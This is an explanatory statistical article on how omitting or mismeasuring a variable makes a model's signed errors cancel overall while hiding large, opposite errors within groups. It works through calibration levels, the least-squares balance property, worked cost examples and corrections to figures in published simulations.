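# Omitted variables and group-level prediction errors: how an average error near zero can hide large, opposite errors across groups

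## Signed errors, averages and omitted variables

A predictive model takes facts about a case, such as a patient's age and test results, and returns a number, such as an expected cost or the probability of an event. The usual first check is whether predictions match outcomes on average. The averages can match exactly even when every prediction is wrong. Suppose a model predicts 1 unit too high for 80% of people and 4 units too low for the other 20%. The average error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. If the 80% and the 20% are different groups, such as two regions or two age bands, the predictions are consistently too high for one group and far too low for the other, but neither error shows in the overall average. This can happen when the model omits a feature that matters for the outcome and differs between the groups.

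### Errors that cancel and errors that cannot

Error means prediction minus outcome from here on, so a positive error is an over-prediction. The absolute error drops the sign, and the squared error multiplies the error by itself. Five people are enough to reproduce the 80/20 case:

| Person | Group | Outcome | Prediction | Signed error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
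| 1 | larger | 8 | 9 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | larger | 10 | 11 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | larger | 12 | 13 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | larger | 14 | 15 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | smaller | 16 | 12 | −4 | 4 | 16 |
| Average | | 12 | 12 | 0 | 1.6 | 4 |

Absolute and squared errors are never negative, so they cannot cancel out, and their averages are zero only when every prediction is exact. However, these averages do not show whether a model's errors differ between groups. The average squared error is 4 if the errors are +2 for everyone in one group and −2 for everyone in the other. It is also 4 if the errors are +2 for half the members of each group and −2 for the other half, in which case the signed errors average zero in both groups. A model that is more accurate overall can even have larger group errors. In a simulation in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), a random forest (a model that averages many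 decision trees) often had a lower squared error on new data than a linear model but could still have larger average errors within groups.

The mean error is the average signed error over a population. The group mean error is the same average within one group, and the error gap is one group's mean error minus another's. In the table, the group mean errors are +1 for the larger group and −4 for the smaller one, so the error gap (larger minus smaller) is 5. An omitted variable is a feature that helps determine the outcome but that the model does not use. The arithmetic is the same whether the modeller dropped the feature or never had it.

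Fu, Liang and Zhang (2021), in *Model Mis-specification and Algorithmic Bias*, simulated the effect with two groups of 10,000 cases each. The outcome was −2 plus two features plus noise. The first feature averaged 1 in both groups, and the second averaged 1 in one group and 3 in the other. When a linear regression included both features, the mean error in each group was about a thousandth of a unit. When it left out the second feature, the overall mean error was still zero apart from rounding error, but the group mean errors were +1.01 and −1.01. Without that feature, the regression in effect adds its average contribution, 2, to every prediction, which is 1 too much for the low group and 1 too little for the high group.

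Studies differ in how they sign errors, so anyone comparing two audits should first check which convention each uses. Fu and colleagues define error as prediction minus outcome and use that definition in their proofs, but the signs in their results table fit outcome minus prediction. The figures above follow the definition. Other work explicitly uses the opposite convention. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), for example, measures observed outcome minus predicted risk, so a positive value means under-prediction.

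### Group errors add up to the overall error

Divide a population of n people into groups so that each person belongs to exactly one. Write n₁, n₂ and so on for the group sizes and m₁, m₂ and so on for the group mean errors. A group's mean error is the sum of its members' errors divided by its size, so that sum equals n₁m₁ in group 1, n₂m₂ in group 2, and so on. Adding these gives the sum of everybody's errors. Dividing by n gives the overall mean error m:

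m = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …

where p₁ = n₁/n is the group share, the fraction of the population in group 1. Nothing in the proof refers to the model, so the identity holds for any predictions at all, including guesses.

When two groups have an overall mean error of zero, their shares p and mean errors m satisfy p₁m₁ = −p₂m₂. Both shares are positive, so the group errors either have opposite signs or are both zero. The sizes of the errors are inversely proportional to the shares, so a group four times as large has an error a quarter the size, and a minority tends to have the larger error. Fu and colleagues call equal group sizes the worst case because both groups then have errors of the same magnitude. This label fits their criterion but could mislead. If the gap between the group errors is fixed at 5 units, equal groups each have an error of 2.5 units in magnitude, while an 80/20 split gives the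 smaller group an error of 4 units.

With three or more groups, an average error of zero puts fewer limits on the error in each group. For example, shares of 50%, 30% and 20% with errors of +2, 0 and −5 average zero. A zero average implies only that the non-zero errors cannot all have the same sign. The identity fails for overlapping groups, such as women and people over 60, because their shares need not add to one. It holds for women and men, and separately for people over 60 and everyone else.

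The same arithmetic applies to real claims data. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2022), a guide for actuaries, fits several models to three quarters of a set of 82,017 workers' compensation claims. The simplest model uses no explanatory variables and predicts about 13,001 for every claim. On the data used to fit it, its mean error for each sex, multiplied by that sex's share of claims, is −969 for women and +969 for men. On the remaining quarter, the figures are −934 and +910, which add up to the overall mean error of −24. These figures are contributions to the overall mean, not mean errors within each sex. When averaged within each sex, the errors are larger for women than for men.

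### Levels of calibration

A zero mean error is the weakest of several things that people mean when they call a model "calibrated". For a question about groups, four levels matter:

| Level | Requirement | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean calibration | The average prediction equals the average outcome in the whole population | Calibration-in-the-large, unconditional calibration |
| Mean calibration by group | The average prediction equals the average outcome in every group of a chosen collection | Multiaccuracy |
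| Calibration at each predicted value | Among cases with the same prediction, the average outcome equals that prediction | Moderate calibration, auto-calibration |
| Calibration at each predicted value within each group | The same, inside every group of a chosen collection | Multicalibration |

Suppose that each person belongs to exactly one group, or that one of the groups is the whole population. Then calibration at each predicted value within each group implies mean calibration by group (by averaging over the predicted values) and calibration at each predicted value (by averaging over the groups). Either of those implies overall mean calibration. None of these implications holds in reverse, and neither mean calibration by group nor calibration at each predicted value implies the other.

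A calibrated model can still have large mean errors within groups. If two groups of equal size have event rates of 20% and 40%, a model that predicts 30% for everyone is calibrated at the only value it predicts, but its mean error is +10 percentage points in the first group and −10 in the second. A mean error of zero in every group doesn't guarantee calibration either. If everyone's true risk is 50% and a model predicts 20% for half of each group and 80% for the other half, each group's mean error is zero, but every prediction is off by 30 percentage points.

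Even together, the two properties do not guarantee calibration within groups. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and half of each group receives a prediction of 30% and the other half 70%. The actual event rates for those halves are 20% and 80% in group A, and 40% and 60% in group B. Both groups average 50%, as predicted, and the predictions of 30% and 70% are exactly right across the whole population. Yet within each group, every prediction is off by ten points. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) call the combination of the two properties "calibrated multiaccuracy" and treat it as a separate level between multiaccuracy and multicalibration.

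The formal definition of multiaccuracy used by Casacuberta and colleagues allows large mean errors in small groups. Its tolerance applies to the average, over the whole population, of the error times a 0/1 marker for group membership, which equals the group's share of the population times its mean error. With a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up 1% of the population could have a mean error of 100 percentage points and still meet the definition.

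Calibration at each predicted value is a strong guarantee for the population as a whole, but not for each group within it. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, shows that treating the patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold is better than treating nobody if and only if the event rate among those patients exceeds the threshold. In the example where everyone gets a prediction of 30%, a clinic with a threshold of 25% treats everyone. This is better than treating nobody for the population as a whole, because the overall event rate is 30%. But the event rate in the low-risk group is 20%, so the clinic would do better to treat nobody in that group.

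In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in a commercial score for selecting patients for extra care. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions by isotonic regression, which replaces nearby scores with the average outcome of the people who have them. On the data used for the fit, each predicted value therefore matches the average outcome of the people who receive it. On separate data, the average prediction was 1.35 conditions and the observed average was 1.36. Yet the converted score under-predicted by 0.78 conditions in a set of patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, about a third of the records, and over-predicted by 0.19 to 0.72 in four healthier sets. For the overall average error to be near zero, predictions for the other two-thirds of the records must be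 too high by about 0.4 on average. The mean error (predicted minus observed) was 0.65 conditions lower for Black patients than for White patients. The records are synthetic, generated from real ones, so these numbers describe the released data and not actual patients.

In clinical statistics, Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, list four levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong. Each level implies those below it. Weak calibration adds to mean calibration the requirement that predictions are neither too extreme nor too close to the average overall. Strong calibration, which they consider utopian, means that predicted risk equals observed risk for every combination of predictor values. But even strong calibration concerns only the predictors in the model, so none of the four levels rules out an error from an omitted variable. For example, a model whose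 only predictor is age could match the observed risk exactly at every age and still over-predict for men and under-predict for women at every age.

### Why the average comes out near zero anyway

Another reason overall mean calibration is weak evidence is that the common fitting methods force it. Linear regression adds a constant, the intercept, to every prediction. The average squared error equals the square of the mean error plus the variance of the errors. If the errors averaged +0.5, lowering the intercept by 0.5 would eliminate the first term without changing the variance. Least squares chooses the coefficients that minimize squared error, so the errors on the fitting data sum to zero.

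Logistic regression, the standard model for yes/no outcomes, behaves the same way. Fitting it sets the derivative of the likelihood with respect to the intercept to zero, which makes the predicted probabilities minus the outcomes sum to zero. If 120 of 1,000 patients had the event, the fitted probabilities add up to 120, regardless of how many predictors the model contains or how good they are.

Actuaries call this the balance property and value it because it sets the total price level correctly. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, credits the general result to Nelder and Wedderburn. It applies to generalized linear models, which include linear, logistic and Poisson regression, when they use the canonical link. This link is the transformation between predictors and prediction that matches the assumed outcome distribution. Wüthrich stresses that the theorem concerns only the estimation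 procedure and holds however the data arose. A model that omits the most important variable therefore satisfies it as exactly as the true model does. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (2021) likewise explains that overall balance is only the intercept's equation and does not guarantee balance locally.

Other models can have an average error that isn't zero. In the workers' compensation data, a gamma regression with a non-canonical link under-predicted by 1,335 per claim on the data used to fit it, roughly a tenth of the average claim, and boosted trees under-predicted by 2,120. Modellers often correct this error after fitting. Fissler and colleagues multiplied each model's predictions by a constant that brought the average error to zero. Modellers can also shift the intercept for the same purpose, which Wüthrich thinks is probably the industry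 standard.

The mean error should also be close to zero on held-out data, meaning cases not used for fitting or tuning, if they come from the same population. It differs from zero only because of estimation error in the fit and chance in the held-out sample, and both shrink as the samples grow. The Poisson regression of Fissler and colleagues had a mean error of exactly zero on the fitting data and +125 on the held-out claims, which is about 1% of the average claim and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.73). Van Calster and colleagues even call the overall average irrelevant when a model is validated on the population used to develop it.

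The mean error is highly relevant in a new setting, because nothing forces the average prediction to match the average outcome there. A model of coronary artery disease from 18 European and American centres over-predicted the disease when researchers tried it on patients in Innsbruck. A large mean error in a new population is therefore informative about the model. A small one is mild evidence that the overall level of the predictions is right, but almost no evidence about the errors within groups.

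The same algebra applies to group averages when the model includes a group indicator, a feature equal to 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. In a canonical-link model fitted without a penalty on its coefficients, each feature's values times the errors sum to zero. For an indicator, that sum is the total of the members' errors, so their mean error is zero on the fitting data. With an intercept and an indicator for one of two groups, both group means are zero. The Poisson regression included sex as a feature, and its share-weighted errors for women and men were both 0 on the fitting data, but +105 and +20 on the held-out claims. When Ye and Li removed the group indicators from their linear model, its group errors grew.

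A group indicator adds the group's average shortfall to every member's prediction but does not recover the omitted variable, so members far from the group average on the missing feature still get wrong predictions. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) notes that minimising squared or logistic loss over group indicators achieves multiaccuracy efficiently, but with considerably weaker guarantees than multicalibration, which some developers pursue as a repair. Multiaccuracy covers only the groups that have an indicator. A model with one indicator for women and one for Black patients has a mean error of zero in each of those groups on its fitting data, but can have any mean error among Black women.

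## How leaving out a variable pushes two groups' errors apart

When Fu and colleagues left one feature out of their simulated regression, the group errors grew from near zero to about one unit, positive for one group and negative for the other. A short derivation gives the size of these errors in any linear model and the conditions under which they are zero.

### The linear case

Suppose the outcome Y depends on two features:

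Y = β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + ε

Here ε is noise that averages zero at every combination of feature values and also within each group. The group condition matters because if the noise averaged above zero in one group, some factor other than X₁ and X₂ would be raising outcomes there, and that factor would itself be an omitted variable.

With both features and plenty of data, least squares recovers all three coefficients. Each prediction is then off only by the noise, so the mean error is zero in both groups. Fu and colleagues point out that this holds even if the groups differ in size or average outcome, or the features are correlated with group membership.

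Now fit the model without X₂. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Find the best straight-line guess of X₂ from X₁, which is d₀ + dX₁. The slope d is the covariance of X₁ and X₂ divided by the variance of X₁, both taken over the whole population. The constant d₀ makes the guess right on average.
2. Put the guess in place of X₂. The part of X₂ that the guess misses is uncorrelated with X₁, so it cannot affect the fitted line. The prediction is therefore β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂(d₀ + dX₁).
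3. Subtract the outcome. The terms in β₀ and β₁ cancel, which leaves an error of β₂(d₀ + dX₁ − X₂) − ε.

Averaging over the members of a group removes the noise:

group mean error = β₂ × (the group's average guessed X₂ − its true average X₂)

If β₂ is positive, the model under-predicts for any group that has more of X₂ than we would predict from its X₁. The derivation doesn't require the group to be recorded, so the formula also applies to groups that nobody thought to check. If the model has more features, the guess of X₂ uses all of them. If several variables are omitted, each adds a term to the formula, and the terms can reinforce or cancel each other.

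For two groups A and B, write Δ₁ for B's average X₁ minus A's, and Δ₂ for the same difference in X₂. Subtracting B's error from A's gives the error gap:

error gap (A minus B) = β₂(Δ₂ − dΔ₁)

The gap between the two groups' average errors equals the part of the group difference in the omitted variable that X₁ does not account for, multiplied by the omitted variable's effect on the outcome. The gap does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more cases with the same features does not change it.

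### An example with medical costs

Suppose a person's yearly medical cost, in hundreds of dollars, is 10 + 2X₁ + 5X₂, where X₁ is age in decades and X₂ is the number of chronic conditions. The model uses age but omits the number of conditions. Group A is 80% of the population and group B is 20%. In both groups, X₁ averages 4 (40 years) with a standard deviation of 1. People in A have one chronic condition on average and people in B have two, and age is uncorrelated with the number of conditions.

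Age doesn't help predict the number of conditions, so d is zero and the guess for everyone is the population average, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. The model becomes 10 + 2X₁ + 5 × 1.2, or 16 + 2X₁, and its average prediction is 24 in each group. The true averages are 23 in A and 28 in B, so the mean errors are +1 and −4. The model predicts $100 too much per person in A and $400 too little in B. The error gap is 5, and the errors weighted by group share sum to zero, as they must.

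Suppose instead that B is older as well as sicker, with an average age of 50 (X₁ = 5). Within each group, age has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the number of conditions, so each extra decade goes with half a condition more. The slope d depends on the variance and covariance in the whole population, which include the differences between the groups. The variance of age is 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 1² = 1.16, and the covariance is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 × 1 = 0.66, so d is 0.66 / 1.16, or about 0.57. B has one more condition per person than A, and the age difference accounts for 0.57 of it. The gap falls to 5 × (1 − 0.57), about 2.16, and the errors shrink to +0.43 in A and −1.72 in B.

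If the covariance within each group is 1, the population covariance is also 1.16, d is exactly 1, and the average error is zero in both A and B. The model still gets individuals wrong because it has no diagnoses. If the number of conditions has a variance of 2 within each group, for instance, the missing diagnoses alone leave a root-mean-square error of $500 per person.

### When the errors vanish

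The slope d mixes two things: how X₁ and X₂ move together within groups, and how the groups differ. Separating them makes the condition for zero error easier to see. Let V be the variance of X₁ within groups and w the within-group slope, meaning the covariance within groups divided by V. If these differ between A and B, take averages of the variances and of the covariances, weighted by group share. With p for the shares, the gap becomes

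error gap = β₂ × (Δ₂ − wΔ₁) × V / (V + p_A p_B Δ₁²)

The last factor is positive as long as X₁ varies within groups, so the gap is zero if and only if the omitted variable has no effect once X₁ is in the model (β₂ = 0) or Δ₂ = wΔ₁. The second condition means that B has exactly as many extra chronic conditions as its extra age would predict, given the relationship between age and chronic conditions within the groups. Because the overall mean error is zero, each group's mean error is also zero when the gap is zero.

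The table applies the formula to several versions of the cost example, all with an 80/20 split. The fitted coefficient on age is 2 + 5d.

| B's extra decades of age | B's extra conditions | Covariance within groups | Fitted coefficient on age | Mean error in A | Mean error in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | +1.00 | −4.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.69 | +0.86 | −3.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.84 | +0.43 | −1.72 |
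| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 9.16 | −0.43 | +1.72 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.16 | −0.43 | +1.72 |

With a covariance of 1.5, the adjustment for age is too large. An extra decade of age usually brings 1.5 more conditions, but B has only one more, so the model now over-predicts for B.

In the bottom row, the two groups have the same number of chronic conditions on average, yet leaving that number out still produces errors. B is older, and older people generally have more conditions, so the model's predictions for B include the effect of extra conditions that its members do not have. The errors depend on whether the groups differ in the omitted variable after allowing for the features in the model, so an auditor who compares only the groups' averages for that variable can miss them.

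Fu and colleagues state the condition in two conflicting ways. In Proposition 2.3.2, they claim that the group errors are non-zero unless each feature has the same average in both groups. Equal averages are sufficient for zero group errors but not necessary. In the row with a covariance of 1, the groups differ in both age and conditions, yet both errors are zero. In Proposition 2.3.3, they give the right condition for the error gap, Δ₂ = dΔ₁, which is equivalent to Δ₂ = wΔ₁. Both propositions also need β₂ to be non-zero, which they don't state.

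On the correct reading, a rich enough set of features can remove group errors even without the missing variable. The stronger reading wrongly implies that any model with an omitted variable and unequal groups has such errors. Exact equality would be a coincidence in real data, but a close match is quite possible when the model has many features that correlate with the missing one.

### Biased coefficients and group errors

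Economists and statisticians usually use "omitted variable bias" to mean an error in a coefficient that someone wants to read as a causal effect, rather than an error in a group's predictions. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the difference between the coefficient from a "long" regression, which includes the missing variable, and the coefficient from a "short" regression, which does not. The paper then extends the idea from linear regression to machine-learned models and bounds the bias based on how much the missing variable could explain.

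The algebra for a linear model is the same as in step 2 above. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls it Cochran's formula, though Cochran credited Fisher. The coefficient on X₁ in the short regression equals its coefficient in the long regression plus β₂d. This extra term biases an estimate of the effect of ageing on cost, but it helps prediction because it lets age stand in for the missing diagnoses.

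Coefficient bias and group error can move in opposite directions. In the top row of the table, the coefficient on age equals its true value of 2, but the model under-predicts B by $400. In the row with a covariance of 1, the coefficient is 7, far from the true effect of age, but the group errors are zero. Showing that an omitted variable barely biases the coefficients therefore does not show that the predictions are right for each group.

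The one coefficient that does bear on group errors is the coefficient on a group indicator. Suppose the analyst adds an indicator for B to the short regression. In the cost example, group membership has no effect of its own, so the indicator's coefficient comes entirely from the omitted variable. It equals β₂(Δ₂ − wΔ₁), by a formula that *Linear Model and Extensions* gives for the bias in a treatment effect. This is the error gap without its last factor. With a covariance of 0.5 and B a decade older, the coefficient is 2.5, while the error gap of the model without the indicator is 2.16.

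The two numbers differ because, without the indicator, the coefficient on age absorbs some of the difference between the groups. It is 4.84 instead of the 4.5 that fits within each group, which narrows the gap a little but makes predictions rise too steeply with age in both groups. The indicator's coefficient is therefore a good test of whether a gap exists, but it overstates the gap whenever the groups also differ in X₁.

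Researchers who study hiring tests have used this kind of regression for decades to look for "differential prediction", meaning over- or under-prediction that differs between groups. They add a group indicator, and its product with the test score, to a regression of job performance on the score. In *Differential prediction and the use of multiple predictors*, Sackett, Laczo and Lippe (2003) examined how leaving out another predictor affects such an analysis. They used 79 pairings of a personality measure from the Army's Project A with a performance criterion. With the personality measure alone, the intercept differed by race in 45 pairings and the slope in 7. Adding a general factor from the military's aptitude test battery changed the conclusion about the intercept in 32 pairings and about the slope in 3.

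That is good evidence that an omitted predictor can often produce an apparent group difference in real data. However, the 32 cases include every change of conclusion, so the difference may have disappeared in fewer than 32.

### How group sizes divide the gap

The weighted group errors sum to zero, so the error gap and the group shares together fix both errors. If G is the gap (A minus B), then

A's error = p_B × G and B's error = −p_A × G

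Each group's error is proportional to the other group's share of the cases, because least squares sets the overall level of the predictions close to the larger group's average. The next table varies B's share in two versions of the cost example.

| B's share | Ages equal: errors in A and B | B a decade older, covariance 0.5: errors in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.50 and −2.50 | +1.00 and −1.00 |
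| 20% | +1.00 and −4.00 | +0.43 and −1.72 |
| 5% | +0.25 and −4.75 | +0.12 and −2.27 |
| 1% | +0.05 and −4.95 | +0.02 and −2.45 |

When B is 1% of the population, the model's average error is close to zero for everyone else and nearly as large for B as the whole gap between the two groups' average errors. If the groups differ in age, the gap also grows as B shrinks, from 2.00 when the groups are equal in size to 2.48 when B is 1%. This happens because a small group adds little to the overall covariance of age and conditions, so the coefficient on age accounts for less of the difference between the groups.

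This pattern makes it odd that Fu and colleagues call equal group sizes the worst case. They borrow the idea of a worst case from *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019), which studies models that must keep the average loss in every group below some limit. *Fair Regression* shows that this is equivalent to minimizing the loss of the worst-served group while keeping the overall loss low. Fu and colleagues use the size of the mean error as the loss, and they call it a worst case when every group has the maximum loss at once.

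Two equal groups meet that description, but only because they tie. For a fixed gap between the groups' errors, the worse-served group's error is the gap times the larger share, so it is smallest when the groups are equal in size.

The average size of the group error per person in the population, however, is largest when the groups are equal in size. With a gap of 5, it is 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 2.5 = 2.5 for equal groups and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 for an 80/20 split. A health insurer concerned with the total money that goes to the wrong group would therefore worry more about equal groups, while someone concerned with how large the error is for members of any one group would worry more about small ones.

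Real spending data show the same division. Zink and Rose (2019), in *Fair Regression for Health Care Spending*, used least squares to predict the yearly health spending of 100,000 privately insured Americans from age, sex and 62 categories of diagnosed conditions. US health insurance markets use similar formulas to set payments to insurers. About 13.8% of the sample had a diagnosis of a mental health or substance use disorder, but the condition categories would have identified only 2.6%. The formula under-predicted spending by $1,872 per person in this group and over-predicted it by $293 for everyone else, a gap of $2,165. If the overall mean error were exactly zero, a gap of that size between groups with these shares would mean an under-prediction of $1,866 and an over-prediction of $299. The reported figures differ slightly because Zink and Rose used cross-validation, in which the model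 never predicts a case it was fitted on, so the mean error need not be exactly zero.

People with these disorders spent $11,520 on average and the others $5,880, a difference of $5,640. A model with no features would predict the same amount for everyone, so its average errors for the two groups would differ by the full $5,640. Age, sex and the condition categories reduced that gap by about 62%. The data do not show how much of the remaining gap comes from unrecorded diagnoses and how much from other faults in the formula.

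The errors depend on each group's share of the data used for fitting. Suppose the developer of the cost model (with equal ages) oversamples B until it makes up half of that data. The guess of X₂ becomes 1.5 for everyone, and the errors become +2.5 in A and −2.5 in B. The gap is still 5. In the population, with its 80/20 split, the model now over-predicts by $150 per person on average. Oversampling here moves error from one group to the other and makes the overall average prediction wrong, but it adds no information about who has the chronic conditions.

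*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) has a related result for squared error in models where the modeler chooses how much weight to give each of two groups. One term in each group's estimation error can raise the loss for one group and lower it for the other. These effects cancel in the weighted total, and when nearly all the weight is on one group, the term is larger for the other group. Equal sample sizes do not remove the problem in this setting, because the groups' features can still have different distributions.

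### What the simulation adds

Fu and colleagues use a simulation to test the algebra and extend it to yes/no outcomes and a flexible learner. The two groups have the same average X₁, but X₂ averages 2 more in the high group than in the low group. Every feature has a variance of 1. The covariance between the features is +0.5 in the low group and −0.5 in the high group, so the covariances cancel when the groups are pooled. X₁ helps predict X₂ within each group, but a single line predicting X₂ from X₁ across all the data has a slope of zero. The formula therefore gives errors of +1 and −1.

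The signs printed in the paper are the opposite of these. The same reversal appears in its introduction, where a more positive error in the protected group indicates higher scores for the other group.

We can also work out the correct signs for the other models. X₁ has the same distribution in both groups, so any fixed rule that uses X₁ alone has the same average prediction in both. The gap between the groups' average errors must then equal the difference in their average outcomes, and the model must over-predict for the group with the lower average outcome. The table shows the corrected signs, and its last column gives the errors calculated from the stated settings, assuming an overall mean error of zero.

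| Outcome | Model using X₁ only | Error in low group | Error in high group | Size implied by the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear regression | +1.01 | −1.01 | 1.00 |
| Yes/no, logistic | Logistic regression | +0.179 | −0.178 | 0.17 |
| Yes/no, probit | Probit regression | +0.226 | −0.223 | 0.21 |
| Linear | Random forest | +0.491 | −0.491 | 1.00 |

With both features in the model, no group error in these four settings exceeded about 0.0013. The errors in the yes/no rows are in units of probability. For logistic regression, leaving out X₂ made the predicted risk about 18 percentage points too high in one group and 18 too low in the other. For probit regression, which uses the normal curve in place of the logistic one, the errors were about 22 points in each direction. The direction and rough size of the effect are not in doubt, but the printed errors are slightly larger than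 the settings imply, and for probit the excess is too large to attribute to chance with 10,000 cases per group.

A flexible learner such as the forest cannot shrink the gap on new cases, where the average predictions in the two groups must be equal and the gap must be 2. The forest's reported gap was half that, probably because Fu and colleagues scored the models on the same cases they used for fitting. The linear regression's overall error of about 10⁻¹⁴ supports this explanation, since that error is guaranteed to be zero only on the fitting data. A forest's prediction for a case it was fitted on is partly that case's own outcome, which pulls the error toward zero. An auditor who measured the forest's group errors on the fitting data would also report half the true gap.

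The simulation's two rows for a curved outcome, which includes squares and a product of the features, do not fit the stated settings. Those settings give average outcomes of 2.5 and 11.5, so a linear model of X₁ alone should have errors of +4.5 and −4.5. The printed figures are the same 1.01 as for the linear outcome, so those rows are best ignored.

For yes/no outcomes, the simulation is stronger evidence than the accompanying probit proof, which assumes that X₂ has the same variance within each group as in the whole population. But a population's variance is the average variance within its groups plus the variance between the groups' averages, so the assumption can hold only if both groups have the same average X₂. In that case, the proof's formula gives group errors of zero.

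## Noisy features, curved models and flexible learners

Collecting more cases does not shrink the group errors of a linear model, but measuring the features more accurately does. Replacing linear regression with a more flexible method helps only to the extent that the features reveal the differences between the groups.

### Noise as a partial omission

Many features are noisy measurements of something else. An exam score is a noisy measure of what a student knows, just as a single blood-pressure reading is a noisy measure of a patient's usual blood pressure. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, showed that such noise produces group-level errors even when it is equally large for everyone and the dataset is infinitely large. They treat an omitted feature as one with infinite noise, so a noisy feature is partly omitted.

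In the simplest version, the outcome is α + βz, where z is the true feature. The model sees only the reading x = z + u. The noise u averages zero, has the same variance for everyone and is independent of both z and the group. Let Λ be the noise's share of the variance of the readings:

Λ = variance of u / (variance of z + variance of u)

Least squares then gives the reading a slope of (1 − Λ)β instead of β. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. It happens because people with very high readings tend to have had some upward noise, so their true values are on average closer to the population average than their readings are. The flatter line minimizes squared error, but it pulls every prediction toward the population average. A group that lies above that average gets predictions that are too low (if β is positive):

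group mean error = Λβ × (population average of z − group average of z)

Subtracting one group's error from the other's gives the main part of Khani and Liang's Proposition 1. The size of the error gap is Λβ times the difference between the groups' averages of z. This is the same linear formula, with z as the omitted variable and its noisy reading as the feature in the model. The signs here are the reverse of theirs because they define error as outcome minus prediction.

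The proposition also covers squared error. Write Δμ for group B's average z minus group A's, Δσ² for the same difference in the variance of z, and p for the shares. Then

B's mean squared error − A's = (Λβ)²Δσ² − (p_B − p_A)(ΛβΔμ)²

A difference in spread therefore affects how accurate a linear model is for each group, but not whether its predictions are too high or too low on average.

Khani and Liang illustrate this with two groups whose outcome equals z. In group A, which makes up a third of the population, z averages 1 with a variance of 0.5. In group B, which makes up the other two thirds, z averages 4 with a variance of 1. The noise has a variance of 1.

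Across the population, z has an average of 3 and a variance of 17/6 (5/6 within groups plus 2 between them). So Λ is 1 / (17/6 + 1) = 6/23, and the slope is 17/23, or about 0.74. The mean error is 6/23 × (3 − 1) = +0.52 in A and 6/23 × (3 − 4) = −0.26 in B.

The paper gives a variance of 8/3 and a slope of 8/11, which are correct only if A is two thirds of the population, contradicting the stated shares. This mistake changes which group has the larger error. With the shares swapped, the errors are +0.27 in A and −0.55 in B.

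The next table uses the stated shares and varies the noise.

| Variance of the noise | Slope | Mean error in A | Mean error in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.92 | +0.16 | −0.08 |
| 1 | 0.74 | +0.52 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 0.41 | +1.17 | −0.59 |
| Unlimited | 0 | +2.00 | −1.00 |

In the bottom row the reading is useless, and the model predicts the population average of 3 for everyone, as if it had no features. The rows above show that cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.25, by averaging four independent readings per person, removes more than two thirds of each group's error. Recruiting four times as many people with one reading each removes none of it. Khani and Liang therefore suggest repeating measurements to estimate the noise and correct for it.

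A more flexible model helps less in this example. It can use the fact that a reading near zero almost certainly comes from group A. But if z is normally distributed within each group and the noise is also normal, even the best possible prediction from a single reading has mean errors of +0.44 and −0.22 in the two groups, so unlimited flexibility and data remove about a sixth of the error.

All of this assumes that the noise averages zero in both groups. If doctors under-diagnose a condition in one group, that group's readings are too low on average. This adds another term to the gap, equal to the fitted slope times the difference between the groups' average reading errors. The term can widen or narrow the gap.

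### Omitting features from real data

Khani and Liang then removed features from three real datasets by adding noise with a variance of 10,000 to one feature after another in random order. The outcomes were violent crime rates in US communities, the final grade averages of US law students and the final grades of Portuguese secondary-school students. They divided one of the datasets into groups in two ways. They scaled every outcome to a standard deviation of 1 and averaged the results over 100 random splits into training and test data. The table covers models without a group indicator.

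| Dataset and groups | Records | Difference in average outcome, in standard deviations | Error gap as features were omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities, by race | 1,994 | 1.10 | Grew |
| Law students, by race | 20,798 | 0.87 | Grew |
| Secondary-school students, by sex | 649 | 0.26 | Grew |
| Law students, by sex | 20,798 | 0.005 | No gap appeared |

Comparing law students by sex provides a control for the comparison by race, because both use the same data and outcome. Men and women have nearly the same average features and grades, and omitting features did not widen the gap between their errors.

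This isn't a demanding test of the theory, though, because once every feature is removed, the error gap must equal the difference in average outcome, which is 0.005 standard deviations for men and women in law school. More generally, if two groups have the same average features and the same average outcome, no linear model can have an error gap between them. The experiments are more informative about robustness, because the gaps still followed the differences between the groups even though the features in these datasets were already imperfect and the relationships were not exactly linear.

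Group size also affects accuracy in the law-school data, where white students make up 86% of the sample. As Khani and Liang added noise, squared error rose more for the minority than for the majority, as the second term of the squared-error formula implies.

### What a group indicator costs

Adding a group indicator to the regression brings both group mean errors to zero, but it also makes predictions depend on group membership. In Khani and Liang's Proposition 2, the model's slope on the reading becomes (1 − Λ′)β and the coefficient on the indicator for B is Λ′βΔμ, where Λ′ is the noise share calculated from within-group variance alone.

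In the example, Λ′ is 1 / (5/6 + 1) = 6/11. The slope falls to 0.45, and the model adds 18/11, or 1.64, to the prediction for every member of B. This model is better by the usual measures, with a mean squared error of 0.45 instead of 0.74 and a lower error in both groups.

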